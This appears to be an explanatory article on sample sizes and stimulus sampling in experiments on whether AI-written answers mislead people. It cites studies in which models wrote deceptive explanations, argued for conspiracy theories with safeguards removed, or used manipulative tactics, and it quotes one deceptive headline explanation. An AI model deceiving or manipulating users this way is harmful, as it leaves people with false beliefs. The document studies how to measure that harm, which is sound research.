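# How many AI answers and participants it takes to show that AI output misleads people

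## What these experiments measure and what they sample

Some of the text that language models write leaves readers with false beliefs. To measure this effect, researchers show participants answers that a model wrote, ask what they now believe, and compare their beliefs with those of people who read something else. The result is usually one number, such as a shift of six points on a scale from 0 to 100. How well that number supports a conclusion about a whole model, or about a kind of deception, depends on how many people took part, how many answers they saw, and how the researchers chose those answers.

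### One experiment, step by step

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people in the United States judged news headlines. The researchers had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write an honest and a deceptive explanation for each headline. Participants rated a headline from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), read the AI's feedback, and could then revise their rating. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, a provider of reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza" for April 2. An earlier preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), includes both explanations for this headline. The honest explanation called it false because the organization had said nothing about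 such an event. The deceptive one called it true and added a plausible detail, a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh.

Three terms help compare this study with others. The *question* is the topic or claim about which researchers measure a participant's belief (here, the headline). The *answer* is the specific AI-written text that the participant reads in reply (here, the explanation). An *item*, which psychologists call a "stimulus", is a question together with the answer shown for it.

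In the simplest version of the experiment, participants rate one false headline on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The researcher randomly assigns 50 people to read the deceptive answer and 50 to read the honest one. If the first group's average rating is 58 and the second group's is 50, the *belief shift* is 8 points. For a true headline, the researcher reverses the sign, so that a positive shift always means movement away from the truth.

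The size of the measured shift depends heavily on what the comparison group reads. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 0–100 scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, so the gap between the two groups was 25.7 points. A reader who compares one study's before-and-after change with another study's gap between groups can therefore be off by a factor of about two. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), the control group instead read static information cards that were slanted towards one side.

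### Four samples in one study

Every experiment of this kind samples participants, questions, answers to each question, and models. Researchers describe the sample of participants in detail but often give less thought to the other three, although each can change the result.

Participants differ by country. Akbulut and colleagues ran their experiments in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, and outcomes differed significantly in 22 of the 24 pairwise tests that compared India with one of the other two countries.

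Results also vary with the topic or question. Costello and colleagues found that the size of the conversations' effect varied with the topic of the conspiracy theory. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people who searched for information with a chatbot. When the chatbot's first answer was wrong, participants' accuracy varied more between questions (a standard deviation of 1.86 in the fitted model) than between people (1.02). The researchers attributed this to one question that participants mostly got wrong.

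The sample of answers is the hardest to see, because a model can produce any number of them and a paper's readers see only the ones the researchers kept. Danry and colleagues began with 40 headlines and had GPT-3 write five honest and five deceptive explanations for each. They ranked these by closeness to the headline and by how little they repeated words, took the top-ranked ones, checked their truth and logic by hand, and discarded further explanations to balance the set. This left 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. The researchers selected explanations this way deliberately, to test deceptive ones at their best. Explanations chosen like this may well mislead people more, on average, than GPT-3's typical output would.

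The evidence is mixed on whether results depend on the model tested. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues asked it to, while GPT-4o with its normal safeguards tried in 97% of conversations. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of 1,035 people in conversation with a manipulative model, repeated its experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash on another 115 people and found almost the same average shift in belief (15.8 points against 15.7). Its authors still call for tests on more model families.

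Random assignment decides which participant reads which text, so the two groups are alike on average in everything else, and a difference between them that is too large for chance must come from the text. It doesn't affect how the researchers chose the questions, the answers or the model. It doesn't make the participants representative either, and most of these studies recruit volunteers from online platforms. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which adapts the standards of older experimental fields, therefore distinguishes internal validity, which is whether the treatment caused the difference in this study, from external validity, which is how far the finding extends to other people, tasks, settings and systems. A study with many participants can still cover few models or topics. Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 participants, but they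 tested one model, Gemini 3 Pro, and their public-policy experiments used three policies per country.

### The running example and its statistics

The calculations use a small invented study. Researchers choose four questions by hand, and for each they pick one misleading answer that a model wrote and one honest answer. They recruit 400 people, each of whom reads one answer to one question and then rates the false claim from 0 to 100. Fifty people read each of the eight answers, so the misleading and honest groups have 200 people each.

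The standard deviation between participants, written σ (sigma), is 25 points, so about two thirds of people who read the same text give ratings within 25 points of the average. The true belief shift for a question is the shift the researchers would find with an unlimited number of participants. Its standard deviation across questions, written τ (tau), is 4 points. If the true shift averages 5 points across questions and follows a bell curve, about two thirds of questions have a true shift between 1 and 9 points. Roughly one in ten has a true shift below zero, meaning the "misleading" answer leaves people slightly better informed. Because each question has only one misleading answer, τ includes differences between both questions and answers, which this design cannot separate. The values of σ and τ are illustrative, and their empirical basis comes later.

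The *standard error* is the typical distance between a study's estimate and the true value, if the researchers could repeat the study many times with new participants. For a difference between two groups of n₁ and n₂ people it is

σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

provided that the analysis compares like with like, question by question. Here that gives 25 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 2.5 points. For any one of the four questions, with 50 people on each side, it is 5 points. The four observed shifts will therefore scatter by about 5 points even when the true shifts are identical, and nobody should read τ straight off the spread of the observed results.

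Suppose the study finds an average shift of 6 points. The 95% *confidence interval*, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, extends about two standard errors either side of that average, from 1.1 to 10.9. A result is *statistically significant* at the 5% level if fewer than 5% of studies would find a difference at least as large when the true shift is zero. Six points is 2.4 standard errors, and about 1.6% of studies would find a difference that large by chance, so the result is significant. Significance doesn't measure importance, because with enough participants a shift of half a point would also be significant.

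*Power* is the probability that a study yields a significant result when an effect of a stated size exists. If the true average shift over these four questions is 5 points, the study has a power of about 52%. At 7 points the power reaches 80%, the level researchers conventionally aim for, so 7 points is this design's *smallest detectable shift*. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new causal claims about AI, which would raise the smallest detectable shift to about 9 points with the same 400 people.

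All these figures come from treating the four questions as *fixed effects*, which means that the estimate covers only those four and its only uncertainty comes from having tested 400 people instead of everyone. An analyst can instead treat the questions as *random effects*, or draws from a wider population of questions that the researchers might equally have used. The standard error then has to include the chance that another four questions would have produced a different average. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) gives the rule of thumb that an effect is fixed when the particular choice doesn't affect the generality one wishes to claim. According to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), anyone who wants a finding to hold for similar experiments with different stimuli needs a model with random effects for stimuli. A regression that contains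 both kinds of effect is called a *mixed model*.

Questions can differ in how far a misleading answer moves people. A *random slope* describes this variation, and τ measures it. Questions can also differ in starting level, because some claims are easier to believe than others whatever the AI writes. The spread between questions in *The Decision to Verify* is of this second kind, since it concerns how often people ended up with the right answer.

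### Layouts

Designs differ in how many items each participant sees. Each participant sees one item in the running example, and each discussed one randomly assigned policy in the experiments of Akbulut and colleagues. Every rating then comes from a different person. Danry and colleagues had each participant judge 20 headlines, with deceptive feedback on some and honest feedback on others. This yields far more data per recruit (589 people gave 11,780 ratings) and lets the analyst compare the same person's ratings under both kinds of feedback, which removes much of the variation that σ describes. But the ratings are not independent, because a credulous participant brings the same credulity to all 20 headlines. Danry and colleagues nevertheless reported a regression that assumed independent errors. Participants who see several deceptive answers in a row may also grow suspicious, unlike those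 who read only one.

Some designs fall in between. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) assigned 25 people to each of several styles of explanation. Each person judged AI answers to many questions but saw only one style, so comparisons between styles also reflect differences between people.

The two conditions can use the same questions or different ones. Danry and colleagues wrote an honest and a deceptive explanation for the same headline, and the running example does the same. This cancels out differences in how believable the headlines are to begin with, but not the variation that τ measures, because a deceptive answer can work well for one headline and badly for the next.

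Alternatively, each condition can have its own questions. *Can We Count on LLMs?* describes a 1964 thought experiment by Coleman, in which an experimenter wants to know whether people perform a language task better on nouns than on verbs. The two conditions can't share words, so the experimenter draws some nouns and some verbs. A second experimenter draws different ones. Each may find a clear difference that comes from the particular words and would vanish with the other's list. An AI study runs the same risk if it tests outright lies on medical questions and selective omissions on financial ones. Topic and technique then change together, so adding participants can't separate their effects.

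### Three claims

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for a well-scoped finding that specifies the population, the treatment, the effect size with its confidence interval, the comparison and the period. For the running example, the finding would read roughly, "Among these participants, reading one of these four misleading answers instead of the honest answer to the same question raised belief in the false claim by 6 points (1.1 to 10.9) immediately afterwards." This is the claim that *these answers misled people*. Random assignment and enough participants support it, and it does not depend on τ.

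A broader claim is that *this model's answers mislead people on average*. This claim covers a population of answers rather than four misleading ones, so researchers have to define that population by deciding which questions to ask, which instructions to give the model, and whether to include answers that mislead nobody. The instructions alone can make a large difference. When Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro to use manipulative tactics in the policy experiments, 30.3% of its responses contained at least one such tactic, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only the covert goal of persuading the participant. An average over either set of responses could be reported as an average for "the model", but neither set necessarily matches what ordinary users receive.

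Researchers may also claim that *a certain feature of an answer is what misleads*, such as a false statement, a confident tone or a missing caveat. Testing this requires two sets of answers that differ in that feature and as little else as possible. Danry and colleagues came close when they compared a deceptive explanation with a bare deceptive label ("This is TRUE"). The explanation added 0.32 points, on the five-point scale, to belief in false headlines. When Costello and colleagues instructed standard GPT-4o to argue only with accurate information, conspiracy belief rose by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, and the share of plainly false claims among the model's checkable statements fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. The reduction in false claims may explain most of the smaller rise in belief, but the instruction could also have changed the tone of the conversation and the choice of evidence, and the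 two belief figures come from separately recruited groups.

When models write freely, their answers rarely provide the contrast needed to isolate the effect of one feature. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) distinguishes false statements from technically true statements that still push the listener towards the wrong answer. Of 3,563 conversations with human and AI persuaders, only 51 contained misleading but technically true statements without any false ones. Human and AI judges also agreed less about which statements were misleading but technically true than about any other category. To test whether such statements deceive people on their own, researchers will therefore have to construct the answers deliberately and justify their choice.

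## The case for sampling many answers and treating them as random

Researchers who create or pick a few misleading answers usually want to draw conclusions about a model or a kind of deception, and so about answers that none of their participants read. Psychologists have long argued that such conclusions require *stimulus sampling*, which means using many items from a defined population. The analysis must then treat the items as random effects, as it already treats the participants.

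### From word lists to photographs

The argument began with experiments on language. The psycholinguist Edmund Coleman, who devised the 1964 thought experiment with nouns and verbs, held that many studies of verbal behavior had "little scientific point" if their conclusions applied only to the words tested. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) quote the remark at the start of their brain-imaging paper, *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*.

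Coleman's point became prominent only when Clark, another psycholinguist, named the error in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). Clark argued that psychologists drew conclusions about language in general but almost never offered statistical evidence that their results would hold for words outside their own lists.

Part of the difficulty was technical. An analyst of that period could test a difference between two conditions in two ways. One test, F₁, compares the difference with the variation between participants, after averaging over words. The other, F₂, compares it with the variation between words, after averaging over participants. Passing both doesn't show that the difference would survive a change of participants and words together, because each test leaves out one source of error. Clark recommended combining them:

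min F′ = F₁ × F₂ / (F₁ + F₂).

With two conditions, F is the square of the observed difference measured in standard errors. Suppose F₁ is 16 (four standard errors) and F₂ is 4 (two standard errors). Then min F′ is 3.2, or about 1.8 standard errors, and a result that looked very strong across participants is no longer significant. Since min F′ is always smaller than F₂, a large F₁ can't make up for a short or very mixed list of words.

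Forster and Dickinson checked these tests on simulated data in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, F₁ or F₂ alone produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. Clark's remedy was too cautious when the words differed little.

Social psychologists face the same problem with photographs of people. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), Judd, Westfall and Kenny proposed mixed models as a general solution, because one regression can include random effects for both participants and stimuli. Their 2017 review, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, adds an example from medicine. Researchers who compare two treatments for depression want a result that holds for other therapists as well as other patients, but they may leave the therapists out of the analysis. The review also cites a meta-analysis in which the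 average study had 80 participants and only 12 stimuli.

Tal Yarkoni took the argument furthest in *The generalizability crisis* (2022). A verbal hypothesis and the statistical model that tests it should cover the same set of possible observations, and Yarkoni argues that in psychology they often don't. The hypothesis concerns people, stimuli, tasks and laboratories in general, while the model allows only for differences between people. One of his examples is a replication project on eyewitness memory, in which many laboratories showed the same video to more than 2,000 people. By this reasoning, a study of misleading AI output that uses one model and one set of instructions has a sample of one for each, and its confidence interval doesn't account for how the results might vary with other models or instructions.

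### The argument in steps

The claim that a model's answers mislead people on average is mostly about answers that weren't in the study. Judd and colleagues point out that psychologists already reason this way about participants. They treat the people in a study as a sample of those who might have taken part, and use the differences between them to judge whether the result would recur with a new group. Wolsiefer and colleagues note, in a paper on tests of implicit attitudes, that if the analyst ignores differences between stimuli, the result extends only to new people who see exactly the same stimuli.

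Answers also differ in how much they influence people. Research on child witnesses shows how much such differences can matter. *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (Wells and Windschitl, 1999) describes conflicting studies, some of which found children less credible than adults, some more credible, and some no different. Each study had typically shown its mock jurors one child and one adult giving scripted testimony. Wells and two other colleagues then used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, and had seven people rate each witness. Credibility varied far more within each age group than between the groups, and a randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult. With only seven raters per witness, some of that variation must come from the raters. Even so, the earlier studies may have conflicted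 simply because each compared one particular child with one particular adult.

If answers differ, the choice of answers adds an error of its own. Suppose that N participants are split evenly between misleading and honest answers, and spread evenly over m questions drawn from a larger population. The squared standard error of the average belief shift is then

4σ²/N + τ²/m.

The first term is the error from testing a limited number of people, and the second is the error from using a limited number of questions, each with one misleading answer. In the running example, with 400 people and four questions, the terms are 6.25 and 4, which sum to 10.25, so the standard error is 3.2 points instead of 2.5. The observed shift of 6 points then has a confidence interval from −0.3 to 12.3, compared with 1.1 to 10.9 when the questions are fixed. The data therefore show that these four answers misled people,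 but not whether the model's answers do so on average.

Recruiting more people reduces only the first term. With four questions, the standard error can't fall below 2 points however many people take part, which limits the study's power.

The argument is weaker when τ is small. Wells and Windschitl accept that researchers needn't prove the absence of meaningful differences between stimuli in categories where nobody has reason to expect any. R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* likewise says that leaving stimuli out of the analysis is not always an error, and that the correct approach is sometimes debatable.

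### Why more participants produce more false positives

Suppose that some of a model's supposedly misleading answers mislead people, others leave them better informed, and the true shift averages zero across all the answers, with the same τ of 4 points. Researchers draw four questions, recruit 2,000 people, and analyze the ratings as if only those four questions mattered.

With 1,000 people on each side, their analysis gives a standard error of 25 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) = 1.12 points, so they will call any shift beyond 1.96 × 1.12 = 2.19 points significant. But the average true shift of four questions from this population also varies around zero, with a standard deviation of 4/√4 = 2 points. Together, these two sources of error give the study's estimates a standard deviation of √(1.12² + 2²) = 2.29 points. The threshold is therefore only 2.19/2.29 = 0.96 standard deviations from zero. On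 a bell curve, 34% of estimates fall beyond that distance in either direction, so about a third of such studies would report a significant effect, although the researchers intended a rate of 5%. Half of these studies (17% of the total) would conclude that the model misleads people, and the other half that it informs them.

With 10,000 people, the standard error in the analysis falls to 0.5 points and the threshold falls to 0.98 points. The actual standard deviation of the estimates hardly changes, at √(0.5² + 2²) = 2.06 points. The threshold is therefore 0.48 standard deviations from zero, so 63% of studies pass it.

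| Participants | Standard error in the analysis | False positives with 4 questions | False positives with 40 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.50 | 13% | 6% |
| 2,000 | 1.12 | 34% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 63% | 22% |
| 100,000 | 0.16 | 88% | 63% |

Any four questions have an average true shift, perhaps 1.5 points, that would appear again if someone repeated the study with the same four answers. Adding more participants measures that shift more precisely, so the result is more likely to be significant, but it gives no information about the answers the researchers left out. The finding is therefore wrong as a claim about the model, even though it is correct for those four answers.

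In this calculation, the false-positive rate depends on the number of participants per question, so 100,000 people on 40 questions produce the same 63% as 10,000 people on four. The rate falls only if the number of questions grows faster than the number of participants. Including the item variance in the analysis would raise the threshold for 2,000 people and four questions to about 4.5 points, which would restore the 5% rate if the analyst knows τ. That rate may not hold if τ has to be estimated from only four questions.

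A small set of items can also reverse the sign of an effect, which Wells and Windschitl call "diametrical error". In one of their examples, adult witnesses are more credible than eight-year-olds on average, but the two ranges overlap by half. If a researcher draws one of 14 children and one of 14 adults, the child is more credible in 21 of the 196 possible pairs, or 10.7%. With a 71% overlap, the figure is 23%. Given enough participants, any of these reversed pairs would yield a significant result in the wrong direction. In the running example, if the true average shift is 5 points, about one question in ten has a shift below zero, and a very large study of one such question would show that the misleading answer improves people's beliefs.

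The same reasoning affects how much weight a study deserves. Wells and Windschitl imagine two experiments on whether men or women are more persuasive speakers. One has 300 participants and a single speaker of each sex, and the other has 150 participants and 15 speakers of each sex. An ordinary meta-analysis would give the first twice the weight, but they argue that the second deserves at least as much. For AI answers, the running example's values of σ and τ support their argument. A study with 300 people and one question has a standard error of 4.9 points for the general claim, compared with 4.2 points for a study with 150 people and 15 questions.

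### The reanalysis of brain-imaging studies

Westfall and colleagues tested how much this omission matters by reanalyzing several existing datasets from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records brain activity while people look at pictures or listen to sounds. The standard fMRI analysis treats participants as random and stimuli as fixed. The reanalysis also gave every stimulus a random effect.

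In one dataset from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans, 111 people viewed 20 angry or fearful faces and three geometric shapes. Under the standard analysis, the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, responded more to faces than to shapes by 26 standard errors, and more to angry faces than to fearful ones by 3.3. With random effects for stimuli, these differences fell to 2.8 and 0.7 standard errors. The estimated responses stayed about the same, but their uncertainty grew so much that the difference between angry and fearful faces was no longer distinguishable from chance.

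The researchers repeated the comparison for 100 regions covering the whole brain. At a threshold of three standard errors, the number of regions that distinguished faces from shapes fell from 59 to 2, and the number that distinguished angry from fearful faces fell from 27 to none. Even the fusiform face area, which had shown the strongest response to faces in the standard analysis, no longer met the threshold. Its response varied widely from face to face, so 20 faces gave only a rough estimate of its response to faces in general.

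The reductions in the test statistics were small where people had seen many different stimuli. In one task, nearly all participants heard the same six language items, and the statistics for these items fell by 45% on average. They fell by only 4% for the task's arithmetic problems, which came from a pool of more than 7,000. Across all datasets and comparisons, the median reduction ranged from 12% to 83%.

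In a random sample of 100 fMRI experiments, Westfall and colleagues found 63 that used several stimuli and clearly called for a conclusion that applied beyond those stimuli. In their simulations, the standard analysis with a 5% threshold gave false positives in up to 65% of cases, close to the 63% calculated for 10,000 participants and four questions.

Some of the drop in the real data may not come from differences between stimuli. Many of the datasets showed everyone the stimuli in the same order, which mixes the effects of order with those of the stimuli. The new model was also somewhat conservative with few stimuli. When the researchers simulated 16 stimuli that didn't differ, the model still weakened the results by about 18%. That bias alone can't explain reductions of 70% or 80%. But those reductions come from studies of brain responses to faces, and the reduction in a belief experiment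 would depend on how much AI answers differ in their effects.

### Why the problem goes unnoticed

Wells and Windschitl suspected that psychologists understand the need for stimulus sampling in principle but fail to notice when a study lacks it. They e-mailed psychology students and faculty at three universities a description of an invented study in which a man and a woman asked 1,020 strangers for directions. 88% of people helped the man and 57% helped the woman, and the fictional researcher concluded that the gender of the person asking affects whether people help. Wells and Windschitl asked the recipients to rate how valid this conclusion was and to list any flaws.

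Some recipients read about a "male accomplice" and a "female accomplice". Others read the same account with the names Frank Miller and Judy Tendore. Replies came from 106 undergraduates, 72 graduate students and 48 faculty members. The table gives the share who pointed out that the study needed other men and women.

| Group | Described by gender only | Described by name |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 0% | 8% |
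| Graduate students | under 10% | 46% |
| Faculty | under 15% | 63% |

According to Wells and Windschitl, 92% of the faculty who read the version without names missed the flaw, even though the e-mail had told them to look for flaws. Respondents who noticed it and said how many more people the study needed almost always asked for one or two of each sex. That would help little, because even if children and adults are equally credible on average, a researcher who picks two of each has a one-in-three chance of getting a sample in which both members of one group are more credible than both members of the other.

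The e-mail experiment used only one invented study, so the argument it supports also applies to it, and its percentages may not hold for other flawed designs. The effect of the wording is still instructive for AI research. "Deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines" sounds like a finding about deceptive explanations in general, while "A story about a bus tour with a stop in Raleigh raised belief in one headline" prompts the reader to ask about other stories, even if the data are identical.

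Wells and Windschitl also reject two common defenses of studies that use one stimulus per category. They argue that even a very large effect can come from the peculiarities of one stimulus. In the witness data, comparing the most credible child with the least credible adult would produce such an effect, although the age groups did not differ overall. The stimuli can also explain an effect that appears only in some participants, even if the theory predicted that pattern. If men keep a greater distance from Stan than from Mary, and women do not, the cause may still be Stan and Mary as individuals rather than their sex.

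### Chance, selection and confounding

A hand-picked set of answers can distort a general claim through chance variation, the way researchers selected the answers, and features peculiar to particular answers, but treating the answers as a random effect corrects only for chance variation.

Even a fair draw of four answers may happen to include two unusually persuasive ones. A random effect adds this chance error, described by the term τ²/m, to the uncertainty of the estimate. Wells and Windschitl see no statistical requirement that researchers draw stimuli at random before treating them as random, and Westfall and colleagues agree that researchers can treat even carefully chosen stimuli as random. Critics object that hand-picked items are not random draws from anything.

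Selecting answers, as Danry and colleagues did deliberately, changes the average shift. Suppose that researchers generate five answers per question and keep the one that seems most convincing. Suppose also that the true average shift of all the answers is zero, that the standard deviation of 4 points comes entirely from differences between answers to the same question, and that the researchers' judgment has a correlation of 0.5 with the answers' actual effects. The highest of five draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen answers will have an average true shift of 0.5 × 1.16 × 4 = 2.3 points.

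A mixed model can't detect this. If the researchers selected 40 answers this way, the model would estimate the 2.3 points with an appropriate standard error, but the estimate would apply only to answers selected the same way. Using 400 answers would make the estimate more precise but leave it just as far from zero. Judd and colleagues describe a related trade-off. Researchers who pretest their stimuli and remove the unusual ones gain power, but they can no longer generalize to unfiltered stimuli.

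Researchers can select unrepresentative answers without wanting to find a large effect. Wells and Windschitl give the example of a study that compares rock with classical music by playing the Rolling Stones and Beethoven. Both may be closer to the ideal of their category than to its average, even though they seem typical. Similarly, a researcher who looks for a clear example of a deceptive answer may choose one that is more deceptive than most.

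Wells and Windschitl treat confounding, which concerns what caused the belief shift, as the most neglected part of the problem. Stimulus sampling affects *construct validity*, which is whether the experiment varied what the researchers say it varied, although psychologists usually discuss it as a question of external validity. If one misleading answer stands for deception and one honest answer for honesty, any other difference between the two texts could explain the result. The misleading answer may be longer, contain a vivid detail, or touch on something participants already half believed. Wells and Windschitl argue that such a study has a functional sample size of one, however many people take part.

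Showing both groups the same question doesn't remove these differences between the texts. A random effect can't help when there is only one misleading answer, because a single answer provides no information about how much answers vary. Sampling many answers helps with features peculiar to each, since a vivid detail in one and an awkward sentence in another tend to cancel out, but not with features that all the misleading answers share. If every misleading answer is longer than the honest answer to the same question, length is as confounded with deception in 40 pairs as in one.

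## The case for a few carefully matched answers

In *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (2025), the behavioral scientists Uri Simonsohn, Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis argue that researchers selecting stimuli should worry mainly about confounds. They want researchers to choose items so that any effect arises for the hypothesized reason. They care less about whether other items would produce an effect of the same size.

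### Choosing items to isolate a cause

Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, treats finding the feature that changed people's beliefs as a matter of internal validity, while Wells and Windschitl placed much the same problem under construct validity. They all therefore agree that one misleading answer and one honest answer can't represent deception and honesty in general, but they disagree about the purpose of additional items.

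On the sampling view, more stimuli bring the average closer to that of the whole population, while on Simonsohn's view they make the results harder to explain another way. He cites *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* as an example of the older approach, which calls for dozens or even hundreds of stimuli. He thinks five to ten can be more than enough in many situations if researchers choose them well and check whether the results agree.

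A few pairs of answers might be enough, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a researcher tests whether true statements with false implications mislead people, and they don't. Each misleading answer will still differ from its honest counterpart in some accidental way, and that difference is as likely to raise belief in the false claim as to lower it. A single pair therefore has an even chance of shifting belief in the predicted direction. If the accidental differences are unrelated, the chance that every pair shifts belief that way is 1 in 32 with five pairs and 1 in 1,024 with ten. The calculation fails if the differences are related, for example because one person wrote all the misleading answers in a livelier style.

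It also assumes that the researcher knows which way each pair shifted beliefs. In the running example, 50 people read each answer, so the standard error for a single pair is 5 points. If the true shift is 5 points for every pair, each has a 16% chance of appearing to shift beliefs the wrong way, and five such pairs would all appear to shift them the right way in only 42% of studies. With 200 readers per answer, that figure rises to 89%, but the study then needs 2,000 people for only five pairs.

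### Mix-and-Match

*Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* describes the usual selection of stimuli in psychology as unsystematic, undocumented and irreproducible. A researcher thinks of some examples and keeps those that seem to work, and nobody else can retrace the choice. The article proposes Mix-and-Match, a systematic and reproducible form of stratified sampling, in which researchers divide the possible items into kinds, or strata, and take some from each. The article also supplies a disclosure form on which researchers report how they designed their study.

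For misleading AI answers, a procedure along these lines could have five steps:

1. State the misleading device under test, such as a true statement with a false implication.
2. List the kinds of question in which the device can occur, such as health, personal finance, consumer products, law and history.
3. Draw two questions of each kind by a written rule, for instance by random number from a published list. This gives ten questions.
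4. For each question, write a misleading answer and an honest one that differ only in the device.
5. Record the lists, the rule, and every answer discarded along the way, with the reason.

A researcher who thinks up ten examples may choose eight about health, and could then mistake something peculiar to health questions for an effect of the device. Strata prevent this. The written rule also makes it harder to pick questions that favor the hypothesis. Danry and colleagues documented their selection, but it relied partly on manual checks, so another team starting with the same 40 headlines might have kept different explanations.

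Two questions of each kind would not reflect what people ask a chatbot, since users may ask about health far more often than about history. An average over the ten questions would describe ordinary use only if the analyst weighted each kind by how often people ask it.

### Comparing the spread with chance

Researchers who report only the average across items are unlikely to notice a confound in one of them. The article's remedy is the *stimulus plot*, which has two panels. One shows each item's average rating in both conditions. The other shows the difference between those averages for each item, with a line for the differences the researcher should expect if every item had the same true effect.

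The line rises because chance spreads the results out even when there are no real differences between them. Simonsohn explains this with five people who each flip 20 coins. Each should get ten heads on average, but it's unlikely that all five will get exactly ten. Sorted from lowest to highest, the typical results are about 7.4, 8.9, 10, 11.1 and 12.6 heads. The line in a stimulus plot rises in the same way, and more steeply when fewer people rate each item or when their ratings vary more.

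In the running example, the observed average shift was 6 points. If all four questions had a true shift of 6 points, their observed shifts would typically be about 0.9, 4.5, 7.5 and 11.1 points. A reader who saw those four numbers without the line might well conclude that one answer was harmless and another highly deceptive.

The table gives the typical gap between the largest and smallest observed shifts when σ is 25 points. In one column the true shifts are identical, and in the other they vary with a τ of 4 points.

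| Questions | Readers per answer | Participants | Gap if true shifts are identical | Gap if τ is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 400 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 500 | 4,000 | 3.3 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 50 | 1,000 | 15.4 | 19.7 |
| 10 | 500 | 10,000 | 4.9 | 13.2 |

With 50 readers per answer, the two gaps are so close that a plot could seldom distinguish real variation from chance, but with 500 they are far apart. Stimulus plots are therefore most useful when effects are large relative to the noise, or when each participant rates many items, as in the studies that Simonsohn reanalyzed.

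### Secrets and power poses

In one of these studies, from a 2022 paper in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, researchers tested whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret transgression if the person did it on purpose. They wrote 20 pairs of short scenarios. In one pair, Ross either brings illegal drugs to a party and takes them, or goes determined not to take any and gives in when a friend offers him some. The original paper reported the averages over all 20 pairs, 2.55 and 3.20, a highly significant difference.

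When Simonsohn and his colleagues plotted the pairs separately, 11 of the 20 were individually significant, and nearly half did not show the hypothesized effect. The largest effect came from a scenario about John, who cuts himself either to cope with emotional pain or by accident while chopping vegetables. Readers may have wanted to reveal the deliberate cutting to get John help rather than to punish a transgression. The effect was reversed for Kathy, who keeps opera tickets secret from her husband either as a surprise or because she forgot to put them on their calendar. Planning a surprise isn't immoral, and may simply be nicer than forgetting.

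Simonsohn calls these explanations speculation and says that the plot doesn't necessarily invalidate the paper's conclusion. The count of 11 is weaker evidence of variation than it may seem, because we would also expect 11 significant results if all 20 pairs had the same true effect and each had a 55% chance of reaching significance. Evidence of variation has to come from the comparison with the expected line. Even then, some pair will always have the largest effect, and people are good at thinking up reasons for it afterwards. A new study could test the explanation by leaving out John or by adding other scenarios in which the person needs help.

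The other reanalysis concerns a 2023 paper in the same journal on "power posing", or adopting an expansive posture. The researchers showed 105 undergraduates 20 sets of four photographs and asked them to choose one person from each set as a partner for a later task. The students chose White partners more often when the partners posed expansively, but the pose made almost no difference on average for Black partners (23% against 22%). The researchers concluded that poses did not influence students' willingness to interact with Black partners.

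The results for individual partners contradict this. Students chose one Black partner 47% of the time when his pose was constricted and only 13% of the time when it was expansive. Pose had individually significant effects for about half of the Black partners, but in opposite directions, so the effects canceled out in the average. Regardless of direction, pose changed how often students chose a Black partner by an average of 12.7 percentage points, compared with 11.0 points for a White partner.

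Noise inflates both averages, because a chance difference counts as positive in either direction. If about half of the students saw each Black partner in each pose, chance alone would produce an average of roughly 6.5 points. But chance would produce a significant difference for only about one partner in 20, so much of the variation must be real. Its cause is unknown. The photographs are not in the paper, and Simonsohn and his colleagues asked for them a couple of times without success. Each student also chose among four people, so a partner's result may partly depend on who the other three were.

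An AI study could go wrong in the same way. If a cautious tone makes some misleading answers more credible and others less, the average shift may be close to zero. A researcher who reports only the average would conclude that tone doesn't matter.

### Are hand-picked answers a random sample?

Yarkoni argues for wider use of random effects. A published commentary objects to this remedy because a random effect assumes that the items are random draws, usually from a normal distribution (a bell curve), and items that a researcher picks by hand are not. Simonsohn also sees no reason why the true effects should lie symmetrically around their average, as mixed models assume. The average of many items tends to follow a bell curve even if the individual effects do not, as is the case with incomes.

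For AI answers, the shape of the distribution of shifts could matter a great deal. Suppose the true average shift is 1 point and τ is 4 points. If the shifts follow a bell curve, about 40% of the answers leave people better informed, and most of the others mislead them slightly. But the same average and τ also describe a model for which 16 answers in 17 have no effect and the other shifts belief by 17 points. This second model is mostly harmless but occasionally very misleading, which calls for a different response from its developer.

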